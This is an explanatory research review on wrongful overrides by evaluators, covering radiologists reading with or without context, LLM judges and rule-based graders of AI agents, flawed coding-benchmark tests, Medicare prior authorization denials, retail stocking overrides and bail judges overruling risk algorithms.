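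Timberg, Hellgren and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of adding comparisons with prior mammograms*, had five experienced radiologists read 200 breast-screening cases twice, at least three weeks apart. In one reading they saw only a new three-dimensional scan, and in the other they also saw a mammogram from about two years before. An odd shadow is less worrying if it also appears on the earlier mammogram. Among healthy women whom the original screening programme had cleared, adding the earlier image cut the recall rate from 26% to 9%. Among healthy women whom the programme had recalled because of the three-dimensional scan alone, the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

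The five radiologists also recalled fewer of the 30 women who had cancer. Their average recall rate for these women fell from 69% to 53%, although the drop was statistically significant in only one of three subgroups. A tumour can grow without looking any different on a flat image, so a comparison can be falsely reassuring. The second reading also included a flat image made from the new scan, which may explain part of both effects.

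Other studies find a similar reduction in false alarms and usually a smaller drop in cancer detection. Akwo, Trieu and Lewis (2023), in *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?*, reviewed 15 of them. The average false-positive rate was 31.4% without earlier mammograms and 19.9% with them, though only two studies reported this measure. The share of cancers detected hardly differed, at 75.8% without earlier mammograms and 73.3% with them. The largest study, by Yankaskas and colleagues (2011), covered over 1.1 million mammograms. Radiologists recalled 14.9% of women without a comparison image and 6.9% of women with one. But these were different women, and those without earlier images probably included many at their first screening.

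A missing medical history can have the opposite effect and lead radiologists to miss tumours. Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, gave three radiologists CT scans from 84 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. The radiologists read the scans first with no clinical information and then, at least three months later, with the details the referring doctor had supplied, excluding any suspected diagnosis. The radiologists found the main tumour in 73% of readings without the details and 83% with them. False alarms fell from 5 in 60 readings to 1 in 60, which was not a statistically significant change. The details helped the least experienced radiologist, whose accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, more than a colleague with 15 years' experience, whose accuracy rose from 85% to 92%.

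Most of the wider evidence suggests that knowing a patient's history helps radiologists. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, 16 of which measured accuracy. Most of those 16 found an improvement and two found no change, but the typical study scored only 4 out of 9 for quality.

Some of the same studies show how extra information can lead an evaluator astray:

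- Leslie and colleagues (2000) compared CT reports written before and after the radiologist saw the referral. Nineteen of 100 reports changed, mostly for the better. In five cases the referral was wrong, and in three of those the report became less accurate.
- Doubilet and Herman (1981) attached different histories to the same chest X-rays. A history that hinted at the abnormality raised the detection rate from 38% to 84%, but all nine false positives were also things that the history had suggested.
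- Babcook and colleagues (1993) used ambiguous chest X-rays of children. Radiologists reported more signs of disease on the normal ones when the accompanying history suggested a lung infection.

Evaluators who change a label after reading an account of the case have not necessarily corrected it. The account can supply a fact they were missing, but it can also lead them to expect something, which they may then see whether or not it is there. The same risk applies when an actor explains a disputed decision.

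### What predicts the direction of the error

Removing context causes wrongful overrides in some settings and wrongful approvals in others. A simple model explains much of this. Suppose a rater flags any comment that seems more likely than not to be abusive, and 100 comments look alike without their context. If 60 are abusive, a well-calibrated rater gives each a 60% chance and flags all 100, including 40 harmless ones. If only 40 are abusive, the rater gives each a 40% chance and flags none, missing all 40. Comments that look alike get the same verdict, so the type of error depends on whether their shared probability is above or below the rater's threshold.

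Radiologists set a low threshold for recalling women because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary test. An unexplained shadow therefore tends to lead to a recall, and an old image that explains the shadow prevents a false alarm. People rating film recommendations seem to give the benefit of the doubt, so they approve bad suggestions when they can't see the request. Raters can also guess wrongly about the missing context, for instance by assuming that strangers who swear at each other are fighting. The comment experiments can't separate the effect of these wrong guesses from the effect of the raters' threshold.

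One can predict which way verdicts will change by asking how the item looks by itself and whether the missing context would mostly excuse or incriminate it. A tweet full of swearing looks bad, but the conversation around it often excuses it. Sarcastic praise looks fine until one reads the insult above it. Reviewers of AI agents' work can make both kinds of mistake, as with the deleted folder and the unchecked refund.

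## How often do automated graders reject good work by AI agents?

In published tests, automated graders have rejected anywhere from none to all of the correct AI agent runs they graded. The rate depends on what information the grader has, how well it uses that information and what it counts as success. A grader that lacks context can reject correct work, just as people who rate a tweet without its thread sometimes condemn a harmless joke.

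### The same judge with and without the steps

The cleanest measurement comes from the simulated customer-support desk, where Mohammadi knew which runs were faulty. A script handled each refund request correctly, and another program made faulty runs by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it. The correct run behind each faulty one is called its *clean parent*. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. The faults included refunding the wrong amount and adding an invented promise to the reply.

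One of the judges was Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs when it saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and none when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one.

The reply-only judge was instructed not to treat its inability to see the steps as evidence of a failure. It still flagged as failures 23 of the 34 correct refunds and 10 of the 16 cases in which the agent rightly declined to refund an order twice. It flagged none of the other 50 correct runs, in which the agent also passed the case to a human instead of paying.

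### Why recall is misleading

A common way to test a judge is to plant faults and measure its *recall*, the share of faulty runs it flags. The reply-only judge flagged 76% of the runs in which the agent refunded the wrong amount, but only 34% of the runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. From these figures alone, one might conclude that the judge was fairly good at catching wrong refunds.

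The judge couldn't detect either fault, because neither changes the reply. Recall was higher for wrong payments only because the judge flagged most refunds, faulty or not, and Mohammadi could plant wrong payments only in cases where a refund was due. *Paired discrimination* removes this effect by subtracting the share of clean parents flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged.

The reply-only judge scored 0 on both of these faults. It scored 0.16 over all six faults, entirely because of the two that change the reply. The judge that checked every step scored 0.83 over all six.

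A judge's recall can also change when the judge gets no better or worse at detecting faults. Mohammadi later reran the reply-only test with a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

### When faults are rare

A judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, falls when faults are rare. Three-quarters of the test runs were faulty, far more than most companies would tolerate. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 runs if only 5% were faulty.

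| Judge | Faulty runs flagged, out of 50 | Correct runs flagged, out of 950 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, reply only | 31 | 314 | 0.09 |
| 14B model, checks every step | 43 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same, with the highest plausible false alarm rate | 43 | 34 | 0.55 |
| 8B model, checks every step | 50 | 950 | 0.05 |

About 91% of the reply-only judge's rejections would be wrong. The judge that saw every step had no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate goes up to 3.6%, and at that rate almost half of its rejections would be wrong. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 370 correct runs with no false alarms. Even at 1%, nearly one rejection in five would be wrong.

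### What made the difference

The two versions of the 14B judge had different instructions as well as different views, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations on 141 correct runs:

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and reply | 32 flagged | 22 flagged |
| Sees every step | 0 flagged | 0 flagged |

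For this model, seeing the steps eliminated the false alarms whichever instruction it was given. The difference between 32 and 22 is small enough to be due to chance.

However, a grader with more information can still judge poorly. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, saw every step but flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero. When it flagged a faulty run, though, it usually named the right step. The test used one small model and one prompt, so it doesn't show which of them caused the false alarms.

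The scripted runs were also unusually tidy. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found nothing wrong with 47 of the runs. The reply-only judge flagged 18 of those 47, and the judge that checked every step flagged 4. Each of the 4 contained a repeated call, which may have been harmless. The checker can't detect two of the six faults, so some of these flags may have been correct. But the false alarm rate of zero on scripted runs probably wouldn't hold for agents that sometimes take an unnecessary step.

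The step-checking judge also missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, including claims that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. A judge that rarely rejects good work can still approve false statements to customers.

### Judges that have the whole history

A harder test is whether a judge can tell which parts of a long conversation still matter. For *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 conversations in which an assistant had to use what it knew about the user. In one, a user looking for a college course says it must be fully online and calls this "non-negotiable". Later, the user's working hours become regular and they say a hybrid course would be fine. The correct response recommends hybrid courses, while the faulty one still insists on online study.

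Judges had to decide whether each response used the user's information correctly, used too little of it or used information that no longer applied. The table shows results for 100 of the conversations, with the full history visible. A judge generally counted as recognising an error only if it also identified which of the two errors the assistant had made.

| Judge | Correct responses rejected | Errors recognised |
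|---|---|---|
| Two people, average | 5.5% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26% | 68% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 29% |

Qwen3-32B rejected fewer correct responses than the people did, but only because it rarely objected to anything. The other models rejected more correct responses than the people did and still recognised fewer errors. The models had the relevant facts, so most of these mistakes look like failures of judgment. Highlighting the relevant messages raised the share of errors recognised by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points.

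Some of the disagreement may come from the benchmark's standard. Two people independently decided how much each fact about the user should count, then settled their differences. Their final decisions matched the benchmark 86% of the time. The conversations are synthetic, and stronger judges have appeared since.

Missing information still made things much worse. On a separate sample of 50 conversations, Liu and colleagues deleted selected messages and averaged the results for five judges:

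| What the judges saw | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|
| Full history | 12.4% |
| History without some unrelated messages | 14.4% |
| Only the final request | 20.8% |
| History without the messages that justified the response | 67.6% |

Judges made over three times as many false alarms with most of the history as with none of it. The college example suggests why. If the messages about regular working hours are missing, the record still contains an emphatic demand for online study, which the correct response appears to ignore. The final request alone contains nothing that conflicts with the response. Partial records may be especially misleading when they include an old instruction but omit the change that replaced it.

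### Fixed rules for web agents

Many benchmarks grade agents with a program that applies fixed rules. Such a program is cheap to run and consistent, but whoever writes it has to anticipate every acceptable way of doing the task. Mohammadi wrote one rule requiring the support agent to take the same steps in the same order as the script. The rule flagged none of the scripted correct runs, but it flagged 27 of the 47 runs by the 14B model that the main checker had passed. In most of those 27, the agent had handed the case to a human more than once.

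The same problem affects widely used benchmarks. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs by agents using websites such as shops, forums and office software. The benchmarks' official rules rejected 44.1% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the answer because it wasn't exactly "Acadia National Park".

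LLM judges tended to make the opposite mistake, approving runs that had failed. The judges that Lù and colleagues tested rejected between 10% and 28% of the successful runs, but at least 30% of the runs they approved had failed, compared with 16% of those approved by the official rules.

The same rules have also led graders to reject correct work by more recent agents. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review every run by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the official grader had rejected. The agent attempted 165 web tasks in each of four set-ups. The grader had rejected 16% to 25% of the agent's successful runs, partly because of strict formatting rules and partly because it overlooked changes the agent had made.

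The share of rejections that were wrong can differ from these figures. It was only 8% to 11% in Gan and colleagues' study, because the agent failed most of the tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in an audit of 150 rejected runs from five benchmarks. The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of them. In another 4.7%, the agent failed because the task itself was broken. One task required the agent to give the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

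As agents improve, a larger share of a grader's rejections will be wrong even if its error rates stay the same. If agents succeeded on a quarter of tasks and the rules were as accurate as those in Lù and colleagues' study, then out of 1,000 runs the rules would reject about 110 of the 250 successes and 723 of the 750 failures, so 13% of the rejections would be wrong. If agents succeeded on 80% of tasks, the same rules would reject about 353 successes and 193 failures, so about 65% of the rejections would be wrong.

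### Flawed tests for coding agents

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The agent sees the existing code and a description of the problem, but not the tests used to grade its change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

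In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type labels. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.

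The 59.4% is the share of audited problems that were flawed, not the share of correct solutions that the tests rejected. One flawed test might reject almost every correct solution, and another only a few. OpenAI also chose problems that its model often failed, where flawed tests are probably more common. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, but the audit didn't cover 362 of the problems in that set.

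OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Another audit, described in *swe bench pro is even worse*, found that between 15% and 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

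"Broken" tasks here include those that wrongly accept work as well as those that wrongly reject it. The engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks to be tests so incomplete that unfinished work can pass. Broken tasks also don't reject every solution. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

A model may also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally good programmer without that memory could have written a sound solution and failed the tests.

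### Strict rules and missing facts

The grader that rejected the sentence about Acadia National Park had the whole answer but applied too strict a rule, so more information wouldn't have helped. The hidden coding tests also had everything they needed to run the agent's solution, but nobody had told the agent which function name they required. Its solution could therefore be correct given what it knew and still fail.

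In other cases, the grader lacks the facts. Dong and colleagues had two AI models review the 150 rejected runs with and without screenshots. The models identified 14 and 10 wrongful rejections with screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them. A second reviewer that lacks information can therefore miss the first grader's mistakes.

A program with fixed rules can grade more accurately than an LLM judge when the program has better access to the facts. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 computer tasks that people had also graded. The program, which read the application's final state directly, matched the human grades on 113 tasks, while the LLM judge, which worked from the agent's actions and selected screenshots, matched them on 95. In some tasks, the screenshots showed only a small part of a terminal window, and the judge had to guess the rest.

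AI models can now write such programs themselves, but the programs are often too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and asked them to write programs that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 30% to 79% of the valid solutions. They did much better on the invalid ones, rejecting 79% to 96%.

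Those high rejection rates are partly misleading because, for the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task, valid or not. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's list of permitted tools left out one that the agent was allowed to use for looking up past disputes, and the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had overlooked the tool in the documentation it received.

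Yin and colleagues examined 16 overly strict programs to see why the models hadn't noticed the problem. For eight of them, the model had tested only solutions that its own rule already allowed, so exposing the problem would have taken a valid solution that did the task in a different way. For the other eight, the model submitted the program without ever getting a complete valid solution to pass. Running one known valid solution would have exposed the problem in those eight.

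## How often do working institutions overrule correct decisions?

Insurers, courts and retailers can't check their overrides against decisions already known to be correct, as researchers can when they test an automated grader. Their records mostly show which overrides somebody challenged. Some of the best evidence comes from American health insurance, where government reviewers re-examined a random sample of refused requests and found that about 13% had met the rules for coverage. That figure leaves out some wrongful overrides, and most of those it includes had little to do with missing information.

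### Prior authorization

Many US health insurers pay for expensive treatment only if they have approved it in advance, a process called *prior authorization*. The doctor who orders the treatment is the actor, the insurer's reviewer is the evaluator, and a denial is an override. After a denial, the patient can go without the treatment, pay for it or appeal.

The most detailed figures concern Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government runs traditional Medicare itself. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to cover at least the same services. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that these insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests that year, or 7.7%. About a quarter of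 those were partial denials, such as approving 10 therapy sessions when the doctor had asked for 14.

The doctor has usually examined the patient and may have treated them for years. The reviewer, a member of the insurer's clinical staff, has the request and whatever records the doctor sent. If nobody recorded that an earlier treatment failed, or nobody attached the note, the reviewer won't know. Decisions are also quick. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers typically answered non-urgent requests in about a day.

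### What appeals can show

A Medicare Advantage appeal goes first to the insurer that issued the denial. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

Appeals succeeded even more often for one common request, admission to a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, examined these requests at 19 insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals.

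| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, non-urgent requests, 2025 | 12% | Not given | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, non-urgent requests, 2025 | 14% | Not given | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace, largest insurers, non-urgent requests, 2025 | 18% | Not given | 43% |
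| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

(Medicaid covers people on low incomes, and the marketplace sells insurance to individuals. The 67% doesn't necessarily mean that appeals became harder to win after 2024, because it covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests.)

The 95% applies only to the 18% of nursing-facility denials that were appealed, so insurers reversed about 17% (18% × 95%) of all these denials. The 82% that nobody appealed could all have been right or all have been wrong. If every reversed denial was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. For all Medicare Advantage requests in 2024, the same calculation gives a range of 9% to 98%.

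Appealed denials aren't representative of the rest because people choose which ones to appeal. A doctor has more reason to spend time on an appeal when the case is strong, which raises the success rate. But a patient who is very ill, or who doesn't know how to appeal, may accept a wrong denial. Appeal rates also differ between insurers for reasons that may have little to do with the quality of their decisions. In 2024, members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials and won about half of those appeals, while members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9%.

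Differences in appeal rules could also explain some of the gap between 67% and the two lower figures. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace have no such step. KFF reports that HHS OIG has suggested the prospect of outside review may make Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at a first appeal. The rules probably don't explain the whole gap, since UnitedHealth reversed 81% of its appealed Medicaid denials without automatic outside review.

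Appeal success rates also vary by type of care. In a companion report from the inspector general, summarised by the American Hospital Association, insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term hospitals, compared with the 95% for nursing facilities.

A contractor called naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and lost 97% of the appeals against its denials. The Medicare Rights Center, citing reporting by the news outlet STAT, notes that naviHealth uses AI to examine patients' care needs. The rate for all reviewers together was 95%, so the small difference gives little reason to blame the AI for the reversals.

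### A random sample of denials

Measuring how often denials are wrong requires examining the ones that nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, using a random sample of 247 denials from the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked each denial against Medicare's coverage rules, and a doctor also read the file if the dispute was medical. If that doctor thought the treatment was necessary, the denial counted as wrong only if a panel of three doctors agreed and the request met the other rules.

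After weighting the sample, the inspector general estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. That comes to about 1,600 denials in one week.

The insurers reversed only about a fifth of these mistakes within three months. They reversed every one that somebody appealed, but most of the patients and doctors never appealed.

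The appeal records and the inspector general's review also give different figures. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. Yet the inspector general estimated that only 2.8% of denied requests both met Medicare's rules and had their denials reversed within three months. Late or partial reversals may explain some of the difference, and the 2.8% estimate has an interval of 1.4% to 5.7%. But insurers may also have approved some requests on appeal that the government's reviewers would have refused, in which case a reversal doesn't prove that the original denial was wrong.

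The 13% probably underestimates wrongful overrides. The reviewers worked from records the insurers supplied. If a doctor knew that a patient had reacted badly to the cheaper drug but never wrote it down, the order would be right given what the doctor knew, but the file wouldn't support it, so the reviewers would count the denial as proper. The panel procedure also favored the insurers, because one doctor's opinion was enough to clear an insurer but not to find against it.

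The false alarm rate, meaning the share of sound requests that were denied, was much lower than 13%. Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 5% of requests in 2018. If the denial rate was similar in 2019, and 13.3% of denials were wrong, then insurers wrongly denied about 0.7% of all requests. The false alarm rate was then below 1%, as long as at least two-thirds of requests were sound. Even so, these 15 insurers handle so many requests that this rate would mean about 85,000 wrongful denials a year.

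### Why insurers refused sound requests

The inspector general's appendix describes 30 of the wrongful denials and gives one or two causes for each:

| Cause | Denials, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The insurer applied criteria that Medicare doesn't have | 17 |
| The insurer asked for documents it didn't need | 9 |
| The insurer misjudged whether the request met Medicare's rules | 9 |
| The reviewer made an error in reading the file | 1 |

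The sample is too small to show how common each cause is across all denials, but the most frequent cause in it was a difference in standards. In one case, a 76-year-old who had had polio needed a walker, and the insurer refused because it allowed only one walking aid every five years and the patient already had a cane. The reviewer knew about the polio and the cane, so more information about the patient wouldn't have changed the answer unless the insurer had also been willing to set its rule aside.

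In 11 of the 30 cases, stricter criteria were the only cause, so whether those denials were wrong depends on which standard bound the insurer. This was unclear in 2019. Medicare's manual required insurers' criteria to be "no more restrictive" than Medicare's own, but officials told the inspector general that insurers could add evidence-based criteria that didn't contradict Medicare's. One insurer required an X-ray before it would pay for a chest CT scan, although Medicare's rules for CT scans state that no general rule requires other tests first. A regulation that applies from 2024 settles more of these disputes by barring coverage rules stricter than traditional Medicare's. The denial rate still rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024, according to KFF.

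An unnecessary request for documents can look like an information gap even when the insurer already has the information. One insurer refused a stronger dose of Botox for an 82-year-old with incontinence, saying it lacked records of her earlier treatment, but the doctor had sent those records with the request. In other cases, the insurer wanted an additional test result, although the inspector general's doctors thought the file already contained enough to decide. Asking for more can be reasonable caution, so some of these cases may reflect a stricter standard of proof. The Botox case was an oversight, as was the case of a 93-year-old who needed a hospital bed. The reviewer thought high blood pressure was the only diagnosis, but the patient also had epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and rheumatoid arthritis.

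The method couldn't detect cases in which the insurer lacked the facts, so none of the 30 shows this, though such cases surely exist. KFF points out that a high success rate on appeal may mean that the first requests were missing documents that doctors supplied later. If the missing facts were already true when the doctor placed the order, the insurer wrongly overrode the order because it lacked information. But if the patient's condition worsened after the denial, the new evidence supports a new decision, and the denial may have been right.

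However, a reversal after new evidence doesn't prove that missing information caused the refusal. An 81-year-old with cancer of the womb needed a CT scan to show how far it had spread. The insurer refused, then approved the scan five weeks later after the doctor appealed and sent more information. The inspector general's panel found that the original request had been sufficient, although the appeal record alone suggests that the reviewer lacked a fact. The insurer had applied its own criterion, which called for signs that the tumour was advanced, and the extra documents probably helped to satisfy it.

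Insurers can also lose track of their own information. The inspector general separately sampled refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and estimated that 18% of these met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's billing rules. In nine of the 26 cases described in the appendix, the insurer had already authorised the treatment. After one authorised operation to replace a heart device, the insurer rejected the surgeon's bill six times because it couldn't find the authorisation. This is the same mistake as in the case of the deleted folder. Software caused most of these payment errors. Such errors are easier to fix than a reviewer's bad judgment, but also more numerous, because a faulty program repeats its mistake until somebody notices. One insurer found that a single routing fault might have affected 163 other claims.

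### The case for checking doctors' requests

Insurers have good reasons to review what doctors order. About 87% of the sampled denials were not shown to be wrong. Providers who are paid for each service may gain from ordering too many, and some commit fraud. Many criminal cases have involved back and neck injections and medical equipment, which also appear several times among the wrongful denials. HHS OIG's audit *Nearly All Skilled Nursing Services Provided by Pinnacle Multicare* recommended that the nursing facility repay $31.2 million for services that didn't meet Medicare's requirements.

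Checking requests in advance can also save money. Traditional Medicare saved about $650 million over four years by doing so for patients who regularly take an ambulance to routine appointments. The government then extended the scheme nationwide, after concluding that it maintained access to care and its quality. A reviewer should also point out when a patient would recover just as well at home, because the alternatives cost much more. In 2018, the average stay cost traditional Medicare $20,124 in a rehabilitation hospital and $11,592 in a skilled nursing facility, compared with $3,089 for care at home.

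But the insurer also has a financial interest in the decision. The government pays it a fixed amount per member, and it keeps what it doesn't spend. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence, just as a doctor's order is if the doctor profits from it.

Whether the 13% is tolerable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. By the break-even rule given earlier, refusing all of these requests does more harm than approving them all only if a wrongful denial is at least 6.5 times as harmful as a wrongful approval. The ratio might be lower for a walker that cost $112. But the refused chest scan would have cost about $150, and the patient needed it to rule out a life-threatening aneurysm.

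### Merchants who overruled a stocking tool

An insurer's reviewer generally knows less about the patient than the doctor does. In other institutions, each side has information that the other lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied one such case at an American auto parts retailer.

The retailer had built a tool that recommended poorly selling products for removal from each store. The company's merchants, the evaluators in this case, could overrule the tool and keep a product on the shelf. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the tool forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history, which no merchant could track for tens of thousands of parts in hundreds of stores. The merchants still rejected more than half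 of its recommendations.

To test whether the merchants' overrides were right, the retailer followed them in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The 12-month trial covered more than 30,000 products. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The average covers products with very different results. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market, but lowered it for established and declining parts, which the retailer sold far more of.

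The researchers think the merchants knew something useful about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts directly from the manufacturer. The retailer has no sales history for those parts yet, so the tool has little data to use. The manufacturers can already see which parts are failing, and merchants hear about it when they talk to their suppliers. For an older part, the sales history contains most of the relevant information, and a merchant who overrules the tool is usually relying on a hunch over better data.

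This is a rare experiment that randomized whether an override took effect, so the difference in profit is good evidence of what the overrides did. It doesn't show what share of them were wrong, because a few expensive mistakes could outweigh many small successes. The experiment also covered only one kind of error by the tool, removing products that should have been kept, because the merchants were deciding whether to keep products it had marked for removal.

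A later study of a large retailer, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, found a similar pattern. Managers improved on a model's forecasts when there was little historical data or the environment was very uncertain. They made the results worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had incentives that conflicted with the company's. In those cases, managers may have overridden the model because they had different aims, so better information might not help.

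### Judges and officials who overrule algorithms

Governments often require a human to check an algorithm's recommendation, expecting the human to notice what the algorithm can't. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and the research on whether people can provide the oversight they require. Green concluded that people usually override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, for instance, judges have often detained defendants whom a risk-assessment tool recommended for release. People also accept bad advice, as when police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

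Green mentions one encouraging exception. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of the errors made by a tool that predicts whether a child will later be removed from home.

A judge's override can be hard to assess because two judges may agree about a defendant's risk but differ in how much risk they will accept. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) therefore compares each bail judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, if a judge released 70% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 70% it rated safest. Any difference in results would then come from how well the judge predicted misconduct, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime, rather than from how strict the judge was.

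By this measure, 90% of the judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, though a few did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

Lack of information doesn't explain the poor results. The judges could see everything the algorithm saw and more, including how the defendant behaved in court. Successful and unsuccessful judges used the information the algorithm had in much the same way, but differed in how they used the rest. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more easily swayed by recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested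 for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants.

One city's judges may not be typical, and other studies are less damning. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised trial of a risk-assessment tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time and made errors at about the same rate as judges who didn't see them. Further analysis suggested that the tool would have done worse on its own, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

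Evaluators sometimes override a prediction they accept because they are applying a different standard. When Virginia gave its judges a tool for sentencing, they were more lenient than it advised toward some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and employment. A judge may accept that a young defendant has a high risk of reoffending and still think the defendant deserves a second chance. That can be legitimate in sentencing, where the law lets judges consider more than risk. The judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, which is much harder to defend.

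## How can wrongful overrides be detected?

A judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Most evaluators who block a decision have the same problem, because they also prevent the result that might have shown the decision was right. Organisations can still estimate how many of their overrides are wrong, but every method depends on conditions that often don't hold.

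### Blocked decisions leave no outcome

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Data have *selective labels* when earlier decisions determined which outcomes were observable. Court records show whether released defendants returned to court, but not what detained defendants would have done if released, and the released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants.

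D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made very small loans and was considering an AI system for decisions that its loan officers made. The repayment record showed which was right when an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but there was no record when an officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, because the loan was never made. If the officers had been reviewing the system's decisions, the company would have learned about their wrongful approvals but not about their wrongful overrides.

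Evaluators get more feedback on what they approve than on what they reject. A loan officer finds out when an approved borrower defaults, but not when a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a lender can end up with too high a credit-score threshold if it approves only applicants above its current threshold and learns only from them.

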